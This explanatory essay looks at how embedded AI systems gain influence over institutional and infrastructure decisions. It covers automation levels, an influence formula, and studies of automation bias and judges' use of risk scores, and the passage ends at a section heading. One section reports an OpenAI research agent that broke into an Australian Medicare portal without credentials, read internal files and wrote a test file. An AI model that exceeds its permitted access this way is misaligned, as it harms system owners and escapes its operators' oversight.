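# AI inside critical infrastructure and institutional decisions: how it gains influence and why outsiders cannot see it

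## What embedded AI is and where it enters a decision

Embedded AI is an AI system that an organisation has built into its working process, so that the system's output routinely feeds a decision or an action. Such systems forecast electricity demand, score loan applications and benefit claims, nominate military targets and sort the alerts that reach a security team. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice reads the answer and may ignore it, whereas an official who works with a screening system opens the files it has put in the queue and may never learn what the others contained.

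Some observers conclude that embedded systems shape events more than the famous chatbots do, more because of their place in a decision than because of their capability. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, more broadly describes AI as already an underlying infrastructure of the United States, present in government, defence and private industry. The group wants new federal protection for the AI sector, so it has a reason to describe the country's dependence on AI as deep.

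Both claims are hard to test while "AI" can mean so many things. US law defines it as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. That can include both a simple scoring formula and a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the leading chatbots.

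A frontier model can also be embedded AI. It becomes embedded in an office's work if the office changes its procedure so that every letter arrives with the model's summary already attached. If a caseworker only pastes a letter into a chatbot now and then to get a summary, the same model is not embedded, even though it is just as capable.

### Critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means, roughly, the systems whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy, health or safety. The American legal definition, which Congress enacted shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their loss would do debilitating harm in one or more of these areas.

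That wording can be interpreted broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), when the Department of Homeland Security asked states and territories to nominate assets, its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. The department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks listed alongside dams and nuclear power plants. A later list, which used set thresholds for deaths, economic loss, evacuations and damage to national security, held 1,404 assets in May 2021.

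The US government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. AI is not one of them, though Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to add it. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, companies can struggle to tell whether they belong to a sector because the definitions are inconsistent and the boundaries overlap.

Other countries draw the list differently. The European Union counts infrastructure as critical if an essential service needs it, and a service as essential if it is crucial for vital social functions, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. The EU directive covers 11 sectors, including public administration, space and food, according to the European Parliament's summary. The directive exempts public bodies that work in national security, defence or law enforcement, and member states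 can add essential services of their own. The National Protective Security Authority's *Critical National Infrastructure* gives the British definition, which includes the essential workers who run the systems as well as the systems themselves. In September 2024 the UK government added data centres to its critical infrastructure, its first new designation in almost a decade.

Much embedded AI is used outside critical infrastructure, under any of these definitions. For example, a lender's scoring model can determine whether a family gets a mortgage, but an error in one application would not debilitate a country.

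### One claim through the decision chain

A decision chain is the sequence of steps from data to consequence: collect, select, recommend, decide, act and record. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a similar scheme for automation in general, with four classes of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The six-step chain separates recommending from deciding because, in an institution, a machine often recommends and a person decides. It also adds a recording step, because appeals and audits depend on the record.

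An invented case, with invented figures, shows what AI can do at each step. A warehouse worker earns 1,340 euros a month and applies for housing support, which her country pays to people who earn less than 1,600. The benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and has enough staff to examine 600.

The office first collects the facts from her application form and a photograph of her payslip. An AI system can read the figures from the photograph and match her to other government records. Here it misreads a 3 as an 8, so 1,840 goes into her file instead of 1,340.

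The office then uses a model to select claims for officials to review. The model, which its supplier trained on past claims, scores each new claim for the chance that something is wrong with it, and the 600 with the highest scores go to officials. The other 9,400 go through automatic checks and on to payment. The income on the worker's form no longer matches the income in her file, so her claim scores high and is among the 600. Another claimant's form is false in a way the model cannot detect. That claim is among the 9,400, and no official opens the file.

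Software recommends an outcome for each claim in the queue. A rule compares 1,840 with the limit of 1,600 and recommends refusing the claim. A language model adds a half-page summary that gives the payslip figure but omits that it came from a photograph.

An official reads the summary and decides. He can open the photograph and see the 3 if he has time and a reason to doubt the figure. Software also made the decision for the 9,400 claims outside the queue, approving each one that passed its checks.

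The office acts by withholding the money through its payment system and sending a letter. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, could do both. It could also open a debt case if the worker had already received a payment.

The last step is the record, which says the claim was refused for undeclared income. A language model may have drafted the stated reasons. If the worker appeals, the tribunal starts from this file. If the supplier later retrains the scoring model on past outcomes, her case goes into the data as a correct hit. The 9,400 also leave records, which show no errors because no person looked for any.

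A person made the decision in this case, and the office could truthfully tell a journalist so. But AI had brought the file to his attention and supplied the figure he relied on, and other software had proposed the refusal. This arrangement is usually called decision support, meaning that a system ranks or recommends while a person formally decides.

### Four degrees of authority

How much a system may do without a person's consent is separate from where it works in the chain. It can inform, recommend, act unless a person objects, or act alone. The easiest way to tell these apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing, such as what happens to the money in the invented claim.

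| Degree of authority | What the system does | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows that two income figures disagree | The claim waits |
| Recommends | Proposes withholding payment and waits for approval | The claim waits, with a proposal attached |
| Acts unless a person objects | Gives notice that it will withhold payment on Friday | The payment stops on Friday |
| Acts alone | Withholds the payment | The payment has already stopped |

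Automation researchers drew finer distinctions than these, in scales that were not written for today's AI. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, reproduces a revised scale by Sheridan and Verplank with eight levels. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and performs it if a person approves. At level 6 it performs the action unless a person disapproves. The computer may choose the same action at both levels, but if the operator is absent or overloaded, the action goes ahead only at level 6. Levels 2 to 5 correspond to recommending, level 6 to acting unless a person objects, and levels 7 and 8 to acting alone, though at level 7 the person is told afterwards. No level corresponds to informing alone, because the scale begins with the choice of an action.

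Parasuraman and his co-authors assigned each function its own level of automation, which helps with a case like the benefit claim. The invented office calls its software decision support, and that label fits the proposed refusal, because an official has to approve it. The label doesn't fit the two earlier steps, where the software acted alone. Nobody approved the figure of 1,840 before it entered the file, and nobody reviewed the scores that kept 9,400 claims out of the queue.

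Security agencies use a coarser division for AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as in a power station or waterworks. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies issued *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The guidance distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations that staff can put through their existing procedure for approving changes, from active AI, which directly influences control. It advises caution with active AI because problems can escalate before operators know about them.

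### Three kinds of system

Older machine learning finds patterns in past data and produces a number or a label. It can forecast tomorrow's demand, score a claim, or flag an abnormal sensor reading, which is called anomaly detection. Each model does only the task it was built for, such as scoring housing claims. The border with ordinary statistics is blurred, and CISA and ASD's ACSC also count statistical modelling as an AI technique.

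A language model takes a request in ordinary words and writes a response. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same request can produce different responses. It can also hallucinate, meaning it produces a plausible falsehood.

An agent is software that uses AI models to choose actions and carry them out, such as by querying a database and then sending a letter. Many agents rely mainly on a language model, though some combine other techniques.

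The kind of system affects how an organisation can check it. The benefits office could run its scoring model on last year's claims and count the mistakes, at least among the claims that somebody examined. A language model's summary is harder to check, since a good one can take many forms and a bad one may be wrong only in what it omits. To check an agent, the office would have to review a sequence of actions, some of which it might be unable to reverse.

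Most long-standing uses of AI in infrastructure are of the older kind. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) traces the scanning of security logs for anomalies back to the 1990s. Its review of US agency reports and other literature on the financial, energy and water sectors found no explicit example of generative AI (the family that includes language models) in operational technology, and it described agents as nascent. These findings date from October 2024 and may be out of date, because the field has had two years to change.

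The December 2025 guidance still describes much the same division, with predictive models close to the physical equipment and language models mostly in the business networks above it. The agencies mix established uses with potential ones, so their scheme does not show which systems operators actually run. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

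Crichton and colleagues often could not tell from their sources which kind of AI an operator was using or considering, or whether the AI was already in use or only a possibility. A statement that a utility "uses AI" may refer to a forecasting model that has run for fifteen years or to a trial that began last month.

### Public benchmarks

Much of what the public hears about the capability of frontier models comes from benchmarks. A public benchmark is a published test set and scoring rule that anyone can use to compare AI models. For example, a benchmark might consist of 500 questions in law and mathematics, each with an answer fixed in advance. A tester puts every question to a model, a program compares the responses with the answers, and the share of correct responses is the score. A model that gets 430 right scores 86% and ranks above one that gets 390 right and scores 78%. Since the questions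 and the rule are the same for everyone, a university can repeat a company's test to check the result. The benefits office's scoring model would probably appear in no such ranking, because the natural test for it is a set of confidential claims. The language model that writes the office's summaries might well appear in several, but testers would have obtained those scores from the model by itself, without office conditions such as the misread payslip and the official's queue.

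## Why a system's position can matter more than its capability

The case for ranking embedded systems above the famous chatbots rests on four premises:

1. An AI system's output changes events only if a person or another system acts on it.
2. The size of the change depends on how many decisions pass through the system, how often its output alters them, and how much is at stake each time.
3. These quantities depend on where an organisation has put the system, and a more capable model does not automatically get a better place.
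4. Some embedded systems of modest capability stand in the path of many high-stakes decisions, while most chatbot answers bear on small decisions or on none.

If all four hold, some embedded systems shape events more than far more capable chatbots do. Other embedded systems, such as a model that sorts a town hall's lost-property reports, have very little influence.

Two academic works that otherwise disagree support the third premise. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that nobody can infer AI's social and economic consequences from technical capability alone. He says a technology becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and cannot replace it without serious disruption. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, think the comparison with infrastructure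 misleads lawmakers. They want policy to treat certain advanced systems as actors in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because of the systems' structural position and effects, not any human quality. Both works are conceptual, and Herrera offers his propositions for others to test, so neither work can establish how many real systems fit the fourth premise.

### A formula for influence

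Testing the fourth premise requires some way to compare a chatbot with a screening tool. The formula below is a bookkeeping device for that comparison, not a published measure:

> influence = decisions made × share passing through the system × decision effect × average consequence of a changed decision

Decision effect is the share of cases in which the decision would have been different without the system's output. A recommendation to refuse a claim does not count if the official would have refused the claim anyway, even if the official read the recommendation closely.

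This example applies the formula to two imaginary systems, and all the figures are invented. One is a public assistant that answers everyday questions, and each query counts as one decision. The other is a tool that screens benefit claims.

| | Public assistant | Screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Share passing through the system | 100% | 100% |
| Decision effect | 2% | 10% |
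| Changed decisions | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Average consequence | €20 | €3,000 |
| Influence | €4 million | €60 million |

The screening tool changes a tenth as many decisions as the assistant, but each one matters 150 times as much, so the tool has 15 times the influence. This calculation doesn't include capability, so the result would be the same even if the assistant were a frontier model and the tool a scoring formula from 2012.

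The ranking could easily change, though. The assistant would match the tool if it handled 150 million queries, or if the tool changed only about 0.67% of claims instead of 10%. The lower rate could occur if officials mostly picked out the same files before the tool arrived. Measuring a decision effect requires finding out what people would have decided without the system, and experiments on how far people follow recommendations give only part of the answer.

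Influence in this sense includes both benefit and harm, so a tool that catches 20,000 genuine errors scores as high as one that causes 20,000. The formula works better within a sector than across sectors because some outcomes, such as a wrongly chosen military target, cannot be honestly priced in euros.

Time to correction is how long a wrong decision stands before somebody finds and reverses it. Suppose the tool's 20,000 changed decisions are all mistakes, and the €3,000 is a benefit of €250 a month that a family goes without for a year. If the office finds and reverses each mistake after two months, the loss falls to €500 per family and €10 million in all. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can look for a second opinion the same evening, but a claimant may not know that a screening tool exists. The main formula leaves out time to correction because it matters only for mistakes,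 and mainly for those whose harm grows with time, rather than those that cannot be undone, such as a mistaken air strike.

### Ding's diffusion thesis and China's "AI Plus"

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole countries. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he argues that assessments of rising and declining powers should give more weight to diffusion, the spread of a technology to the people and firms that could use it. Many scholars look at where inventions happen and which country dominates the leading industries of the day, such as textiles or chemicals. Ding thinks this gives too much weight to novel advances.

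Jeffrey Ding's argument depends on what he calls general-purpose technologies, which nearly every sector of an economy can adopt. He gives electricity as an example in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. A country that gets such a technology into all its workplaces gains a little in each of them for decades. Ding thinks the balance of power shifts because of these gains rather than those from leading in one new industry. He also thinks China is worse at spreading technology through its economy than most accounts suggest, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*.

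If Ding is right, having the best model is not enough to make a country powerful. That fits the third premise but does not establish the fourth, because his thesis is about economic growth and national power. In the formula's terms, it mostly concerns how many decisions pass through AI. A country could diffuse AI widely while embedding very little of it, for example if every clerk consulted a chatbot now and then.

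China's "AI Plus" policy combines the two. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), the country's executive branch, called for "broad and deep integration" of AI with six fields by 2027: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. It also called for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

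Much of the document describes embedding in the strict sense. It encourages firms to build AI into their strategic planning, organisational structures and business processes, and calls for improvements in how industrial systems perceive, decide and execute. For government, it lists uses of AI in handling paperwork from start to finish, public tenders, early warning for public security, and command and decision-making.

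The headline targets are a poor guide to whether that happens. The State Council counts smartphones, cars, home appliances and wearables among its smart devices, so consumers could raise the rate substantially without any office changing its procedures. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that the plan gives no guidance on how officials will measure penetration. The plan also lets regions and institutions proceed according to their own conditions. The policy still aims to improve capability, through better basic models, more computing power and more efficient training.

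### Frontier models inside institutions

An obvious objection to this argument is that institutions are embedding frontier models too. Anthropic's Claude has run inside Maven, an American military targeting system. Civil services are buying the same models the public uses. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study of officials in Germany, Switzerland and the UK, reports that the British Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini and that the Ministry of Justice has a deal with OpenAI to give ChatGPT to 2,500 civil servants.

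A system's position can matter more than its capability, because the same model can have far more influence where an office builds it into the procedure than where staff consult it now and then. This argument depends on comparing positions and fails if it compares kinds of model instead.

A licence does not show whether staff use an AI system for occasional help or as a fixed step in a procedure. Redbox, an assistant that the British government built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. That is about five messages per user per week, which looks more like occasional help. By October the government was winding Redbox down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free to many departments. Australia's health department has given all its staff Copilot Chat but restricts it to approved uses on a register, according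 to a statement that ANU Cybernetics reproduces. Whether Copilot Chat is a fixed step in the department's procedures depends on what those uses are.

The objection does partly weaken the third premise, because capability affects position. An office is more likely to attach an AI summary to every file once the summaries are good, so better models can increase both the share of decisions that pass through AI and the decision effect. The premise still holds in a weaker form, which is that capability makes a position available but somebody still has to put the model there.

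### Chatbots with a mass audience

In the invented example, the assistant needed 150 million queries to match the screening tool's total influence. That is not many for a chatbot used worldwide, while the number of benefit claims in a country is limited. So one popular chatbot could easily have more total influence than any single screening tool.

Nobody has the figures to compare all chatbot use with all embedded AI, so the example cannot show which kind of AI shapes events more overall. It supports a narrower conclusion about influence per use, which is 40 cents for each query and €300 for each claim. That difference matters to a claimant or a regulator looking at one system.

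Averages also hide the occasional very powerful user. Suppose one of the 200,000 decisions the assistant changed was a minister's and moved €60 million of public money. That single conversation would raise the average consequence from €20 to about €320, and the assistant would overtake the screening tool.

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, mainly Claude, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested the prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. They were fairly simple, such as which podcasts he should appear on and what "digital inclusion" means. The government rejected later, broader requests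 as "vexatious".

AlgorithmWatch also tested how such prompts can affect an answer by writing requests like those officials might make and varying the details. In one example, the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer, and the researchers changed only the politician the briefing was for, from a Social Democrat to a Christian Democrat. The model reversed its answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. Similar changes elsewhere did not have this effect, and the tests were small, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often.

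None of this reveals a decision effect. Wildberger describes going back and forth four or five times and thinking in between, and he might have reached the same view with a notepad. The decision effect is also unknown in AlgorithmWatch's most dramatic case, where the stakes were enormous. Observers noticed that the formula behind the American tariffs of April 2025 matched what several chatbots offered as a way to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch thinks the administration probably took the formula from a chatbot but calls the example "admittedly unprovable", so the decision effect could have been anything from zero to one.

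This objection is therefore stronger than the last one. A chatbot that a minister consults in private can matter a great deal without being embedded, and the evidence that would show how much is mostly unavailable. It may also become embedded without anyone formally deciding to embed it. If officials habitually draft briefings with chatbots and pass them up to ministers, the chatbot has become a step in the decision chain, even if the formal procedure doesn't include it. Few institutions seem to prevent this outright. In the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, only 7 of 40 public bodies said that they had specifically blocked or restricted public generative AI tools on their networks.

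### Slow adoption in high-risk sectors

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would doubt the fourth premise for another reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish AI methods, the applications developers build from them, and the adoption of those applications. Each moves at its own speed. New methods can arrive every few months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades.

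Safety is part of the reason institutions adopt AI slowly. Hospitals have tried systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, but these often fail in real use, according to a Prospect article about research on the subject. Unusual situations have also held back self-driving cars for years. If institutions are this slow where errors are dangerous, AI may not yet be involved in very many high-stakes decisions.

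Much embedded AI is old, and a sector that is slow to adopt new technology can have plenty of simple models in routine use while it hesitates over language models. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little influence from this year's frontier models in a power station, but a much weaker reason to expect little from a forecasting model installed fifteen years ago.

A system that performs poorly can also have influence. A sepsis alert that is often wrong still changes decisions if doctors respond to it, though it changes few once they have learned to ignore it. The failures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite are evidence against the usefulness of these systems, but they don't measure how much the systems affect decisions.

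The two authors support the third premise. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes a big gap between models and products, and warns that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful. Their critics mostly dispute other claims. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a slow transformation can still be of a new kind, so gradual effects would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Either side could be right about that without affecting the fourth premise, which depends on where systems are deployed now.

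### Agents that act from outside

The first premise depends on somebody acting on an AI system's output, but an agent can act on its own and may not need a place in the institution it affects. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs how an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal run by Services Australia, drawing on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had set the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to make the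 server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

The direct damage appears to have been slight. The portal was an old, standalone system that researchers use for aggregate figures. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

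Discovering the break-in took much longer than carrying it out. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but the company did not notify the agency until 10 September. It wrote to a public tip-off inbox, where staff found the message the next afternoon. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

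The formula gives this agent zero influence over Medicare claims, because no claim passed through it. Services Australia says in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* that it does not use AI to process claims and that people make the final decisions. Yet the incident changed what the Australian government did. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that in November Albanese accepted every recommendation of a rapid review, including a requirement that AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

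The agent's position still determined what was at stake. It reached a server full of aggregate statistics, and the same skill inside a payment system could have affected people's income. But the agent got to the server through its own capability, and no organisation had put it there. The third premise, that an organisation chooses where a system is placed, therefore fails for agents that can break in. The argument has to be limited to the influence that institutions give AI by building it into their work. Intrusions need a separate assessment in which capability counts for much more.

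## How recommendations change what people decide

In the invented benefits case, an official had the power to approve the warehouse worker's claim, but he refused it because software had misread her payslip. We can't tell from this power alone how often officials stop such mistakes, or how many of their decisions would be different without the software. Two offices can give their staff the same right to overrule a system, and the system can still change far more decisions in one office than in the other.

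### Four routes to influence

A system can influence a decision by selecting what people see, setting a default, framing a case with a score, or making it risky to disagree.

Selection takes effect before the official has anything to decide. The invented office's model left 9,400 claims out of the queue, so no official could correct their scores. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, despite contrary evidence. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong guidance, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system issued no alert. Selection can have the same result as an error of omission without any bias, because an official who never receives a file will miss whatever is wrong with it even if he distrusts the software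 completely.

A default takes effect unless somebody intervenes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 that involved the American Patriot missile system and killed three people. The system's automated tracking and its method of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones both failed, and standard practice was to leave it on its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues note that if staff are following standard procedures when they trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the errors come from decisions higher up, not from operator bias.

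A score can frame a case by making a policy choice look like a measurement. The Public Safety Assessment, an American tool, scores the risk that someone under arrest will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula then combines these scores with other information, such as a jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, to recommend cash bail or release (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). Two counties could therefore give the same person the same scores but opposite recommendations. A judge who sees only the words "cash bail" can't tell how much of the recommendation is prediction and how much is local policy.

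The fourth route is blame. If the benefits official approves a flagged claim that turns out to be false, the file shows that he ignored a warning. If he refuses an honest claim on the software's advice, he can point to the recommendation. So following the recommendation is safer for him, even when he doubts it. Kahn and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action with the same outcome, which would be another reason to leave a default alone.

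Accountability can also make people less likely to defer to a machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and suggests that this matters for experts in the public eye, such as judges. The effect may depend largely on whether people must answer for every wrong outcome or only for those where they overruled the machine.

### Measuring a decision effect

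The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that people follow, is the easiest figure to collect. It cannot show on its own that recommendations change decisions, because people might have made the same decisions without them.

In this invented example, two offices each handle 1,000 claims. Software produces a recommendation for every claim, but officials see the recommendations for only a random half.

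| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match a recommendation the official saw | 450 of 500 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Decisions that match a recommendation the official did not see | 430 of 500 (86%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Difference | 4 percentage points | 40 percentage points |

Both offices could report that their officials accept 90% of recommendations, even though the software changes far more decisions in office B. Splitting the claims at random makes the two halves alike on average. If managers showed recommendations only for the hardest claims, nobody could separate the software's effect from the difficulty of the claims.

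The difference is also only the minimum share of decisions that the recommendations changed. In office A, they might push 7% of decisions towards the software's answer and 3% away from it, perhaps because some officials distrust it. The table would still show a difference of 4 points, although 10% of decisions had changed.

Researchers can instead ask people for an answer, show them a recommendation and let them reconsider. This shows each change directly, but people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it. An official who receives a file with the recommendation attached never makes that first, independent judgement. Neither method measures the effect of selecting which cases reach people unless the experiment also varies that selection.

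### Judges and risk scores in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is especially useful because real institutions rarely withhold recommendations at random. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The researchers calculated the PSA's recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge only in a randomly chosen subset. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published an analysis of interim data in 2023. Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues then used a slightly updated version of the data, with 1,891 cases, to test whether the recommendations improved decisions.

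Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by only about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Judges who saw it made the recommended decision in 716 of 948 cases (75.5%), while judges who did not see it made the same decision in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%).

The published counts also show that the tool moved judges in both directions. When it recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 43% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 52% if they had. When it recommended release, the share given cash bail fell from 15% to 11%. These changes almost cancelled out, leaving the overall share of cash bail decisions at about 25% in both groups, so the tool's effect would not have been visible in the county's bail rate alone.

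It is harder to establish whether the decisions got better, because nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom the same unknown number, N, would behave well if released without bail. Judges release 650 of these N people in the group with recommendations and 640 in the group without. They therefore impose needless bail on N − 650 people in the first group and N − 640 in the second, a difference of 10 whatever N is.

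Using this kind of reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy. They also estimated that the PSA would have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who did not need it. A large language model in the judge's place would also have done worse. The team presents these results as an illustration of its method, since the data are interim and one county does not represent every court. Still, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research in *Man and Machine* and similarly conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

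### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Other people may be easier to sway than judges, who are used to making up their own minds. Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on the simple military task of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned the task and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft in partly obscured pictures.

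After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them, so the rate must have been higher when the advice contradicted them.

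In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little. The pattern is real but weak, since their statistical models explain at most about 2% of the variation in who switched.

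Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer is not necessarily automation bias. Kahn and colleagues examined this more closely in May 2025, when they repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the statistical model predicted that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the comparison group would follow AI advice that was wrong.

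The researchers think military education may explain the gap but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% right in practice against 52%, although the model adjusts for this. The cadets also took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar.

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, and it can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

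Their experiment appears to show that this error is far more common than automation bias. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1%, while they followed wrong advice in only 3.9% and 9.0%. But the rejection figures are probably too high. They were calculated from 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. Under the experiment's design, counting every easier round with AI advice would give similar totals of 524 and 1,560, so the "rejections" seem to include rounds in which participants had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

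Nobody in these experiments had a career at stake or a backlog of cases, so the results provide little evidence about the blame route. Snow interviewed frontline public servants for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that they most often combined an algorithm's output with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. These are the officials' own accounts, though, and a person may not notice how much a score has shaped a view that seems independent.

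### Selective adherence

Whether people follow advice can also depend on what they already believe. The public administration researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work Horowitz and Kahn cite, call this selective adherence. In one experiment, they gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and described the prediction as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no sign of automation bias.

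Another experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

The tool's average effect on decisions would hide this problem. Suppose officials accept 60% of a tool's warnings about one group and 40% of its warnings about another group of the same size. The overall acceptance rate is 50%, and an audit of the software could find that its warnings are equally accurate for both groups. Yet people in the first group would face the consequences of a warning 50% more often. The unequal treatment would come from human review, which many people expect to prevent it.

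### Language models and combined performance

Most of these experiments used simple scores or imaginary advisers. Modern language models can explain their recommendations and answer questions, so they might persuade people more often or help them more. The broadest evidence measures performance, not how many decisions changed.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from more than 100 experimental studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. It reports differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. Combining them brought gains when the person was stronger and losses when the AI was.

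In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier review. The pattern hardly changed. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, although the second figure is based on only 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

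The first of these gaps implies that language models do change what people produce, since people could not improve if they ignored the output. The second shows that adding a person often wastes some of what the AI could have done. Neither gap measures a decision effect, because neither shows how often people take the AI's advice. A person might take it in 80% of cases and be wrong to reject it in the other 20%, or rarely take it and benefit greatly when they do.

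There are other reasons for caution. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the review excluded preprints, so it probably includes few tests of the newest models. The review's more practical finding is that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only an association.

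The advice a language model gives also depends on which supplier's model is used. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* describes a test of eight models on a workplace dilemma about a colleague who seemed impaired in a critical job. Some models readily advised a formal report when the risk was high. Mistral's standard model never did, but in a high-stakes aviation case it recommended immediate escalation once the researchers turned on its "thinking" mode. The test shows that advice differs between models and settings, but it did not involve managers, so it does not show whether anyone would act on the difference.

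### Rules that require human oversight

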